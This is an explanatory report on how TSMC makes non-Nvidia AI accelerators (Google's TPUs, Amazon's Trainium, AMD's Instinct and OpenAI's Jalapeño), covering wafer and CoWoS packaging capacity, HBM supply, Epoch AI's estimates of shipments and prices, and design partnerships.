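# TSMC and AI chips other than Nvidia's: Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, AMD's Instinct and OpenAI's Jalapeño

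## How TSMC makes AI chips for other companies, and what limits the number

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, or manufacturer of chips designed by other companies. TSMC says its annual capacity is equivalent to more than 17 million 12-inch wafers, the silicon discs on which it builds the chips. Its customers include most designers of AI accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Nvidia is the biggest of these designers, but TSMC also makes Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, AMD's Instinct series and Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI announced in June 2026 and is now shipping.

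Nvidia and AMD sell merchant chips, which any buyer can order. Google, Amazon and OpenAI have custom chips, designed for their own needs. These are also called ASICs, or XPUs by Broadcom, an American chip firm that helps design several of them. Google and Amazon are hyperscalers, companies that run cloud data centers at the largest scale, and they can fill whole buildings with their own accelerators. Using these chips frees them from Nvidia's prices and delivery dates, but their orders still compete with Nvidia's for the same factory lines at TSMC, so TSMC's capacity limits how many chips each company can get.

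### From architecture to server

Engineers begin designing an accelerator by choosing its architecture, which includes how many multiplying units the chip will have, how much memory it will hold, and how fast it must exchange data with neighboring chips. They write this out as logic and simulate it. In the next stage, physical design, they turn the logic into a layout by placing billions of transistors and routing the wiring between them. They also check that signals arrive on time and that the chip will not overheat. The layout must follow TSMC's rules for one manufacturing process, or node. (Names such as "3 nm" refer to generations of process and no longer give the size of anything on the chip.) Other foundries have different rules, so moving a finished design to Samsung or Intel means redoing much of this work.

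At tape-out, the customer sends the finished design to TSMC, which makes a mask for each patterned layer of the chip. Fixing a mistake after that means paying for new masks and waiting for another pass through the factory.

Companies that use TSMC differ in how they design their chips. Google designs the architecture of its TPUs, and its design partner, Broadcom, turns that into a chip that can be manufactured. Amazon relies on an in-house team, Annapurna Labs, with help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip. AMD designs its Instinct chips, has TSMC make them and offers them to any buyer.

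Fabrication takes some 5,000 steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, and wafers often wait in batches of 25 for machines that process them one at a time. TSMC then tests the wafer and cuts it into pieces of silicon called dies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power available for AI, estimates that 50 to 85 percent of dies typically work at advanced nodes. The share is lower for larger dies because they are more likely to contain a defect.

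The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron rather than TSMC. They make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed it data far faster than ordinary memory could. HBM is the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD spent $52.1 billion on chip components in 2025, including $31.5 billion on HBM.

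TSMC joins the processor and memory using a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It mounts the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a layer of very fine wiring, then attaches the interposer to a substrate that connects it to a circuit board. In the older version, CoWoS-S, the interposer is one piece of silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (2026) gives its maximum area as 3.3 reticles. A reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once. CoWoS-L replaces most of the silicon with a cheaper wiring layer, keeps small silicon bridges where dies need dense connections, and reaches 5.5 reticles.

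The finished package still has to pass its final tests, then be mounted on a board, installed in a server and connected to a network. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) reported on December 4 that Broadcom had named optical components and printed circuit boards as limits on its supply. A shortage of either can stop output even when the chips are ready.

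### How many wafers a chip needs

Epoch AI uses two formulas to convert a number of accelerators into the factory capacity they take up:

logic wafers = units ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = units ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

Packaging yield appears in both because a failed package wastes the good dies inside it. It also wastes the HBM, so the institute divides its memory estimate by the same yield.

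Epoch AI estimates that 310,000 of Google's seventh-generation TPUs (TPU v7) shipped in the first quarter of 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 232,000 to 399,000. If 16 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer and 97 percent of them work, those TPUs would have needed about 20,000 wafers (310,000 ÷ (16 × 0.97)). TSMC's capacity was around 70,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2025, or 210,000 a quarter, so the TPUs would have taken up roughly 9.5 percent of a quarter's capacity. Packages enter the line about eight weeks before the finished chip ships, so Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of the packaging to the quarter before shipment.

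The yield is the safer of the two assumptions. Epoch AI gives 95 to 99 percent for CoWoS-S, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, put the current figure above 98 percent in May. The assumption of 16 packages per wafer is less certain because neither Google nor TSMC publishes the number, but we can check it roughly from the geometry. Intel, a competitor with an interest in the comparison, says that interposer packaging uses only about 60 percent of the available area, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*. If that holds for a whole wafer, 16 packages would mean interposers of about 2,650 square millimeters, or 3.1 reticles, which is close to the CoWoS-S maximum. However, Tom's Hardware reports that Google moved to CoWoS-L with this generation, whereas the institute's model still has TPUs on CoWoS-S.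 At CoWoS-L's full 5.5 reticles, only nine packages would fit on a wafer, and the same 310,000 chips would need about 35,500 wafers, or 17 percent of a quarter's supply. The true number of packages per wafer is probably between nine and 16.

### Who used the capacity in 2025

Epoch AI needed the total supply of each component to turn such counts into market shares, but TSMC publishes only some of the data required. For logic, Epoch started from TSMC's revenue at each node. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers, which is about 400,000 wafers at an estimated $20,000 each. The research firm SemiAnalysis arrived at 385,000. For CoWoS, Epoch drew a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates, and for HBM it scaled up from the memory makers' revenues and market shares. For demand, it applied the formulas to its own estimates of chip sales, then shifted the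 results ten weeks earlier for logic wafers and eight weeks earlier for packaging and memory.

| Share of 2025 supply | Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD together | Nvidia alone | Left for Google, Amazon and AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | about 87% | 58.5% | about 28.5% |
| HBM | about 90% | 69.3% | about 21% |
| Advanced logic wafers (3 to 5 nm) | about 10% | 7.4% | about 2.6% |

Within the last column, Epoch AI attributes about 13 percent of CoWoS to Google and 8.6 percent to AMD, which leaves around 7 percent for Amazon. For HBM, the shares are 8 percent for Google, 7 percent for AMD and 6 percent for Amazon.

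Nvidia's share of HBM grew from 45.6 percent in 2024, but the estimates suggest that Google, Amazon and AMD did not lose share. All four designers together used about 66 percent of HBM in 2024, so the other three had about 20 percent. A year later they had about 21 percent of a market that had doubled. Nvidia gained share from other buyers, especially Chinese ones, which US export controls cut off from most HBM in December 2024. Its chips also needed more memory, with 288 gigabytes in a B300 compared with 80 in the older H100.

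These numbers are probably too low for Google and Amazon. Their chips pass through outside partners, so unsold stock does not appear on Google's or Amazon's balance sheets, and the institute did not count it. JP Morgan's estimate for 2025 is higher, at 96,000 CoWoS wafers for Broadcom compared with the institute's 81,000 for Google, though the bank's figure may include chips for Broadcom's other customers.

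Packaging and memory were thus the scarce components, but by the end of 2025 packaging was less scarce than memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 99 percent of CoWoS supply in the first quarter and 84 percent in the last, after TSMC had expanded its lines. By then they were using 97 percent of the world's HBM.

### Why 2026 looks different

A 10 percent share of advanced logic wafers does not leave much room to grow if other customers want the remaining 90 percent. Epoch AI estimates that Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than all four accelerator designers combined, and phone and computer makers have no reason to give theirs up.

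TSMC's packaging capacity has also been growing much faster than its fabrication capacity. TSMC told its 2026 technology symposium that CoWoS capacity would grow by 80 percent a year between 2022 and 2027, and its combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity by 25 percent, according to Tom's Hardware. If accelerator output keeps pace with packaging, a 10 percent share of logic wafers becomes about 14 percent after one year and 21 percent after two, leaving a smaller share for other chips. The pressure on capacity is greater at 3 nm, as accelerator designers have been moving there from 5 nm.

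Reports from 2026 are consistent with this. Chen (2026) wrote in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that 3 nm wafers, 2 nm wafers and CoWoS were all in short supply in September. Chen's supply-chain sources said that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's resources but that Amazon's Annapurna had obtained more 3 nm capacity. In October TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the gap between supply and demand was still very large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, as 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. EconoTimes expects both wafers and packaging to stay under pressure through 2027 and 2028.

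New factories will not change this quickly. Global Semi Research, an analyst newsletter, expects the next phase of TSMC's main 3 nm site to begin mass production in late spring 2027 at the earliest. TSMC's second Arizona factory should follow in the third quarter of that year, and another 3 nm factory in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2028, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*. For 2 nm, SemiWiki, a trade site, relays forecasts of 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with demand already higher. Meanwhile, TSMC is converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm. This is fairly cheap because the newer process reuses 85 to 90 percent of the tools, but it leaves less capacity for customers who still need 5 nm.

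CoWoS packaging capacity was still "extremely tight" in July, according to Wei, as Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. TSMC publishes a growth rate for this capacity but no wafer count, so outsiders have to estimate its size. The estimates Epoch AI collected for the end of 2026 range from 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month. More recent ones are higher. In July, equipment makers spoke of more than 130,000 by the end of 2026 and a target of about 200,000 for 2027, with optimists hoping for 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year, according to 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives the same 130,000 but dates the 260,000 to 2028.

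This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the numbers come from supply-chain talk in Taiwan. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, calls the 2027 figure "market chatter" and adds that equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. TSMC's own growth rate gives the figure some support. At 80 percent a year, output would grow from 70,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 126,000 a year later and 227,000 at the end of 2027. But that rate is a five-year average, and TSMC may not reach it every year.

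Nvidia accounts for about 60 percent of CoWoS demand in 2026, and Broadcom and AMD together account for another 26 percent, according to Tom's Hardware. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share to rise and Nvidia's to fall in 2027 (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*).

### Intel as a second source of packaging

Google has apparently started looking elsewhere. In June 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that Google had ordered more than 3 million TPUs from Intel for 2028. Intel declined to comment and Reuters could not verify the story, according to TechSpot's *Intel stock jumps after report claims Google ordered 3 million AI chips* (2026). Analysts disagreed over whether Intel would fabricate the wafers or only package the chips, according to TechNews' *是晶圓代工，還是先進封裝* (2026).

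The order is probably for packaging alone. Google had spent months testing Intel's packaging before the order, and Quartz (2026) noted that Intel cannot yet match TSMC in advanced chipmaking. In July SemiAnalysis reported that Google's ninth-generation TPU would use EMIB-T, an Intel packaging technology. Tom's Hardware pointed out that using EMIB-T does not require Intel's fabrication processes. If the order is only for packaging, TSMC would still make the logic wafers and the memory companies would still make the HBM, but Intel would join them together.

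Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) uses small silicon bridges instead of an interposer. The bridges are set into the substrate where two dies need a dense connection, and all other wiring runs through the substrate. Bernstein analysts estimate that EMIB costs a few hundred dollars a chip, against $900 to $1,000 for CoWoS on a processor in the class of Nvidia's Rubin, but they warn that Intel lacks a production record with outside customers. EMIB's wiring is also coarser everywhere except at the bridges. In plain EMIB, power takes long, resistive paths around each bridge, which EMIB-T corrects with vertical connections through the bridge.

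As of June, no named outside AI company was using EMIB in volume production, and SK Hynix was still testing whether its HBM worked reliably with it, according to Tom's Hardware. Even if all goes well, EMIB will provide limited relief. At the 16 packages per wafer assumed earlier, 3 million TPUs would use about 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month for a year, or 8 percent of a monthly capacity of 200,000. Freeing that capacity would matter a good deal to Google. But those TPUs need about the same number of logic wafers whoever packages them, so if TSMC is short of logic wafers in 2028, a second packaging supplier will not add many chips.

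### Counting in H100-equivalents

Chip counts are a poor guide to computing power because accelerators differ so much. Epoch AI therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. The conversion compares peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI.

For the last quarter of 2024, the institute counts 173,436 of Google's TPU v6e chips as 160,903 H100-equivalents, or about 0.93 each. The older TPU v5e counts for only 0.2 by the same calculation. Google received about 609,000 TPUs of all types that quarter, and Nvidia sold about 681,000 H100 and H200 chips. In H100-equivalents, the TPUs come to 283,000, well under half of Nvidia's total for those two models.

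The unit doesn't account for memory or software. An H200 counts as one H100, although it has 141 gigabytes of HBM and the H100 has 80. Memory matters because a chip generating text often has to wait for data from it, which leaves the arithmetic units partly idle. A chip reaches its peak speed only when every arithmetic unit is busy, and how close it comes depends on its compilers and on how much work engineers have put into adapting a model to it. Two accelerators with the same rating can therefore run the same model at quite different speeds.

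## Google's TPUs and OpenAI's Jalapeño: chips supplied through Broadcom

Broadcom supplies most of Google's TPUs. According to Epoch AI, it turns Google's architecture into a manufacturable chip, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for Jalapeño. Google does not publish how many TPUs it receives, so outsiders have to work it out from Broadcom's accounts.

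Besides charging for its engineering, Broadcom buys the HBM for each chip and adds 15 to 20 percent to the price, according to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026). Broadcom was Google's only design partner from 2015 until December 2025, when the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek joined the program, Tom's Hardware reported.

### Ironwood and the eighth generation

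The first TPU was a plug-in card for inference, which means running a trained model to answer queries. The second could also train models, and Google then roughly alternated between chips suited to training and chips suited to inference, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026*.

The seventh version of the TPU, Ironwood, reached cloud customers in November 2025. TechSpot reported that TSMC makes it on a 3 nm process. Google links up to 9,216 Ironwoods into a pod, a group of chips that can work as one machine. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* gives the pod's peak speed as 42.5 exaflops, or about 4.6 petaflops (4.6 thousand trillion operations a second) per chip. Google sells Ironwood for both training and inference, although Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, calls it an inference chip and Epoch AI groups it with the training chips.

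In April 2026 Google announced two eighth-generation chips, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that either chip can do the other's work, but less efficiently.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Training | Inference |
| Design partner | MediaTek | Broadcom |
| HBM | 216 GB in 6 stacks | 288 GB in 8 stacks |
| HBM bandwidth | 6.5 TB per second | 8.6 TB per second |
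| Memory on the processor | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic | 12.6 petaflops | 10.1 petaflops |

The 8i is slower at arithmetic than the 8t but has about 1.6 times as much memory bandwidth per petaflop. This suits inference, which memory often slows down. The chips also use different networks. Google can join 9,600 of the 8t chips into one pod for a large training run. In an 8i pod, data crosses at most seven links to reach any other chip, compared with 16 in Google's older layout, so users wait less for each answer.

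Google's announcement does not name the manufacturing process. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC makes both chips on its 3 nm process family, whereas heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* described the compute dies as "apparently" 2 nm. The 3 nm report is more credible because heise online hedged and seems to have swapped the design partners.

As of mid-November, Google Cloud still listed the 8t and 8i as "coming soon", along with two additions, the 8tx and 8i Max. The 8tx is for confidential inference and small training runs. The 8i Max has twice the computing power and memory bandwidth of the 8i. Google says it fits twice the silicon into the same rack, so each unit will probably use about twice as much of TSMC's capacity.

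### Which partner handles which chip

In April, heise online linked the 8t to Broadcom and the 8i to MediaTek. But on the earnings call for the quarter that ended on August 2, Tan said that Broadcom had begun production shipments of the 8i, "ahead of the MediaTek version v8t", according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

MediaTek does not name its customer, and told investors in April only that it was designing an accelerator for a large US cloud company (MediaTek, 2026). But its schedule fits Tan's account. Initial shipments began in September, after Broadcom's first 8i shipments, according to EconoTimes' *MediaTek Expects US$2.5 Billion From First AI Accelerator Program in Q4 2026* (2026). Counterpoint Research also identifies the 8t as the MediaTek chip.

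Google does more of the work itself on the 8t. It designs the compute die, which does the arithmetic, and buys the HBM directly. MediaTek supplies the I/O die, which moves data on and off the chip. Epoch AI puts the usual price of HBM at $10 to $20 a gigabyte, so the 216 gigabytes in an 8t would cost about $2,200 to $4,300. Avoiding a markup of 15 to 20 percent on that memory would save Google about $320 to $860 a chip.

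In April, Google extended its collaboration with Broadcom to 2031, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026). In August, Marvell, a US chip designer, disclosed a July 29 agreement to develop custom chips for Google too, according to DIGITIMES's *Google、Marvell長約先擋博通 聯發科短期影響相對有限* (2026). More partners give Google more bargaining power over design fees and memory prices, but they don't add to TSMC's capacity, because all of these chips still need a foundry.

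### How outsiders estimate price and volume

Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs by dividing Google's spending with Broadcom by the price of a chip. Neither figure is public.

To estimate Google's spending, Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's revenue from AI chips, which was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024. Broadcom's executives have said that 65 to 70 percent of this revenue comes from custom accelerators and the rest from networking chips, which puts accelerator revenue at $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Broadcom had one other large accelerator customer that year, Meta, which reported spending about $987 million with the company. That leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. The same method gives about $13 billion in accelerator revenue for fiscal 2025, of which Epoch AI attributes around $12 billion to Google.

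For price, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the logic dies, HBM, packaging, and the circuit board and power parts around them. It then applies Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the selling price left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

If an Ironwood costs Broadcom $5,000 and the margin is 60 percent, Google pays $5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $12,500. Epoch AI's median estimate is $12,000.

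| TPU version | Available from | Cost to produce | Median price to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | May 2022 | $1,100–1,500 | $3,400 |
| v5e | August 2023 | $950–1,400 | $2,700 |
| v5p | December 2023 | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 |
| v6e | October 2024 | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | November 2025 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 |

Epoch AI considers a Broadcom margin of 50 to 65 percent plausible, which would put the price of a chip that costs $5,000 to make between $10,000 and about $14,300. The investment bank UBS estimated the margin at 55 percent. Tan rejected a suggestion of 45 to 50 percent and said AI chips would earn margins similar to those of the rest of Broadcom's semiconductor business, which had a 68 percent margin that quarter. One research firm estimated Ironwood's price at $8,000, The Information at $12,000 and another analyst at $13,000.

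The product mix can change the count even more. At Epoch AI's prices, $12 billion would buy one million Ironwoods or 2.9 million v6e chips. Epoch relies largely on conversations with TPU experts to estimate how many of each chip Broadcom delivered. The mix matters less for estimates of total computing power, because the more expensive chip is also faster. A v6e is about 0.93 H100-equivalents and an Ironwood about 2.3, so $12 billion buys roughly 2.7 million H100-equivalents if spent on v6e chips or 2.3 million if spent on Ironwoods.

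Google's share of Broadcom's revenue was fairly easy to estimate in 2024, when Broadcom had only two main customers for accelerators, but it is getting harder as Broadcom adds more. HSBC expected Google to account for 78 percent of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026, down from about 90 percent in estimates for 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. The average per chip therefore rose from about 2.1 H100-equivalents to 2.5, as newer models replaced older ones.

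A rough check against Broadcom's latest results suggests that 800,000 TPUs is about right. Broadcom earned $16.7 billion from AI chips in the quarter that ended on August 2, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, and 73 percent of that came from custom accelerators. If Google's share of the custom accelerator revenue was 78 percent and each TPU cost $12,000, Broadcom sold about 790,000. The close match is partly luck, since Broadcom's quarter and the calendar quarter share only July and sales were rising quickly.

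Epoch AI's count covers only Broadcom's shipments, so it leaves out the 8t. Counterpoint Research expected about 400,000 MediaTek-designed TPUs in 2026, and MediaTek expects $2.5 billion from the TPU program in the fourth quarter. That works out to around $6,000 a chip, half the price of an Ironwood. The lower price makes sense if Google is paying for the memory separately. MediaTek forecasts about $16 billion from the program in 2027.

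Google's reported production targets are 5 million TPUs in 2027 and 7 million in 2028, according to TechSpot. At its recent rate, Broadcom would supply 3.2 million in a year. Counterpoint Research forecasts even higher production, including nearly 5 million TPUs from MediaTek alone in 2028, but its forecast depends on TSMC and Intel having enough packaging capacity.

### From Google's data centers to other companies

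For most of the TPU's history, outside customers could use the chips only by renting them in Google's data centers. That changed as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, started ordering them in very large numbers. SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that Anthropic wanted at least 1 million TPUs, and Anthropic and Google confirmed this in October. In December, Tan said Anthropic had placed a $10 billion TPU order that Broadcom had announced earlier without naming the customer, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

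Companies now usually describe orders of this size by the electrical power the equipment will need. Broadcom plans to deliver 1 gigawatt of Ironwoods to Anthropic in 2026 and 5 gigawatts of the 8i in 2027, with perhaps another 10 gigawatts in 2028. Tan expects Anthropic to be Broadcom's largest accelerator customer in 2027, ahead of Google. To help pay for this, Broadcom has brought in the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, and in June it closed the first $35 billion of financing, for Anthropic's initial gigawatt.

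Anthropic's S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the US public, showed roughly $400 billion of computing commitments tied to TPUs, according to *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026). This is promised future spending, so it is a poor guide to how many chips Anthropic will have in any given year. Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium.

Google has also started selling complete TPU systems. It delivered the first ones to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026 and expects most of the revenue from its existing agreements in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*.

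Oracle announced on October 27 that it would offer TPUs in its cloud, making it the first large cloud company other than Google to do so. Deployment will start in 2027, but the companies have not disclosed the price, the models or the number of chips, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026). The same week, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips* reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs, citing one unnamed person and giving no financial terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google's Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) described the plan as part of an effort to add computing power quickly. Oracle's plan is therefore much firmer than OpenAI's, though the size of both is unknown.

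Broadcom expects its AI revenue to double from about $58 billion in fiscal 2026 to $115 billion in 2027, and again to $230 billion in 2028. Tan said on the August-quarter call that Broadcom had secured supply for both years and that demand for 2027 was higher still. The forecasts are for shipments, and he warned that customers might not install the chips on time if data centers or memory are late.

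### Jalapeño

OpenAI began work on its own chip in mid-2024, but outsiders knew little about it for more than a year. The $10 billion order that Broadcom announced in September 2025 was from Anthropic, for TPUs, but Broadcom didn't name the buyer at the time, and Counterpoint Research and others assumed it was OpenAI.

OpenAI and Broadcom reached an agreement in October 2025. Tech Digest reported that OpenAI would design the accelerators and Broadcom would develop and deploy them from the second half of 2026, with a total capacity of 10 gigawatts. The two companies unveiled Jalapeño on June 24, 2026. OpenAI wanted more computing power, lower costs and less dependence on Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026).

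Jalapeño is for inference only, so OpenAI still needs other chips to train its models. OpenAI designed the architecture, Broadcom turned it into a manufacturable chip and supplied the networking, and the electronics manufacturer Celestica worked on the boards and racks. OpenAI (2026) says the project took nine months from initial design to tape-out and that its own AI models sped up parts of the work. *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a SemiAnalysis article by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), dates the tape-out to November 2025 and counts about 16 months, starting from when OpenAI began hiring the team. The article describes the development as extremely fast by either count.

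TSMC makes Jalapeño's main die on N3P, a version of its 3 nm process, and the die is about the size of a full reticle. A smaller I/O die uses another version of that process. The chip's memory is HBM4, a newer generation than the HBM3E in Google's 8t and 8i. Shan and colleagues think Samsung probably supplies it. Jalapeño can read 15.4 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 8.6 for the 8i.

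#### How fast it is

In June OpenAI said only that early tests showed performance per watt "substantially better than current state-of-the-art". Tan went further on Broadcom's earnings call, saying that Jalapeño beat Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems at inference, was comparable to the newer Vera Rubin on OpenAI's workloads, and could run frontier models at half the cost of a GPU. Both companies stand to gain from these claims.

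Shan and colleagues came closest to an outside test. OpenAI invited them to its lab, where they watched Jalapeño run part of SemiAnalysis's own benchmark on open models such as DeepSeek R1. With one user at a time, it generated more than 700 tokens (pieces of words) a second on DeepSeek R1. Its answers to a set of math problems were about as accurate as those from Nvidia chips. It produced more output per megawatt than Vera Rubin did in its best published results, and about the same output per dollar. Unlike Jalapeño, Rubin used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

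However, OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and the analysts verified only some of the runs in person. The tests used single requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Long tasks with many steps put more strain on memory and networking, and SemiAnalysis had not yet seen Jalapeño run its benchmark for such tasks. Shan and colleagues also consider the comparison with Blackwell somewhat unfair, since Blackwell uses older memory. The results make it likely that Jalapeño is a competitive inference chip, but they don't show how it would compare with Rubin in everyday service.

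Tan's claim that the TPU 8i matches or beats Rubin has less support. The 8i peaks at 10.1 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, while Shan and colleagues give 17.5 petaflops for just one of Rubin's compute dies. The 8i could still do well on cost, power or memory-limited work, but Tan gave no measurement to support the comparison.

#### How many will ship

Broadcom says it shipped Jalapeño in the quarter that ended on August 2. It probably shipped few chips, because Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that OpenAI had only engineering samples. They expect production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of that year's output near the end.

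Tan said on an earlier call that OpenAI has a contractual commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 as part of the 10 gigawatts planned by 2029, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Shan and colleagues put the power for 128 Jalapeños and their host computers at roughly 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 1.3 gigawatts would run about 1 million chips, or fewer if the total includes cooling. Broadcom shipped nearly that many TPUs in the third quarter of 2026.

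## Amazon's Trainium and AMD's Instinct: an in-house chip and a merchant chip

Amazon keeps more of the work on its chips in-house than Google usually has. Annapurna Labs, a chip designer Amazon bought in 2015, leads Trainium's development and also designs Amazon's Graviton server processors and Nitro networking cards. Marvell and Alchip, a Taiwanese design firm, help turn the architecture into a chip that TSMC can make. According to Epoch AI, they reportedly earn much less from this work than Broadcom does from the TPU.

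SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, a third of the median cost estimate for Google's Ironwood. The figure is plausible because Nvidia's B200, a more complex chip with twice the memory, costs around $6,000 to produce. Nvidia charges at least $30,000 for it, and Amazon avoids most of that margin by designing its own chip.

Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's peak speed, so its $4,000 cost works out to roughly $6,000 per H100-equivalent. By the same calculation, Google pays about $5,200 for Ironwood and $4,400 for the TPU v6e, including Broadcom's markup. The $4,000 probably excludes the salaries of Annapurna's engineers. Amazon's approach therefore costs much less than buying from Nvidia, but perhaps no less than Google's.

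### From Inferentia to Trainium4

Amazon's first AI chip, Inferentia, came out in 2019 and was for inference only. Trainium followed as a training chip, but Amazon now uses it for both training and inference. In February 2026 Amazon said that Trainium2 ran most of the inference on Bedrock, its service for renting access to AI models.

| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|
| Generally available | Late 2024 | December 2025 |
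| TSMC process | 5 nm | 3 nm |
| HBM | 96 GB | 144 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 2.9 TB per second | 4.9 TB per second |
| Peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic | 1.3 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops |
| Chips in the largest UltraServer | 64 | 144 |

An UltraServer is Amazon's equivalent of Google's pod. It is far smaller, so a large training run has to send more of its data between UltraServers, over the slower data-center network.

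SemiAnalysis recently tested Trainium3 on its inference benchmark and found that it delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026). But Nvidia is already replacing the GB300 with Vera Rubin, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, began renting out servers with the newer chips on December 1. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said these servers were two and a half times as fast at inference as the GB300 servers, according to *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026). Whether Trainium3 still delivers more performance per dollar than Nvidia's chips depends on what Rubin costs.

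Amazon also introduced Trainium3SR that day, a system that adds a second chip to speed up inference. A model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token at a time, rereading its weights and the stored conversation from memory for every token. Trainium3 handles the first stage, and the new chip handles the second using SRAM, a fast memory built into the processor. Amazon's Ergo model reaches 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the two chips together, according to *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026).

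SRAM takes up far more silicon per gigabyte than HBM does. If Amazon builds many of these systems, it will need less HBM for each unit of inference speed but more logic wafers, which are also running short. Trainium3SR is still in limited preview.

Trainium4 should reach production in the second half of 2027. Garman said it would have ten times Trainium3's speed in 4-bit arithmetic, five times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory, which works out to about 25 terabytes a second and 288 gigabytes. The tenfold increase partly reflects a low starting point, since Trainium3 is no faster in 4-bit arithmetic than in 8-bit. The gain will be smaller in H100-equivalents, which use 8-bit speed.

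### How many Trainium2 chips there are

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, and in March Epoch cut its estimate to match.

The first estimate rested on evidence from Project Rainier, a group of data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic. From satellite data and Amazon's statements, Epoch AI estimated that about 714,000 Trainium2 chips were running in New Carlisle, Indiana, at the end of 2025, and another 320,000 in Madison, Mississippi. To get from these two sites to a total, it used a formula of this kind:

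total = chips at Rainier ÷ (Rainier's share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all chips)

It put the first share at 70 to 85 percent and the second at 60 to 90 percent, which it called a rough guess. The model as now published gives a central estimate of 1.9 million chips and a range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that range.

At the midpoints of both shares, Rainier would have 58 percent of all Trainium2 chips. If the site counts and Amazon's total are both right, Rainier had 74 percent and Anthropic had at least 87 percent. That would leave few chips for Amazon's own services and other customers, so the site counts were probably somewhat high too.

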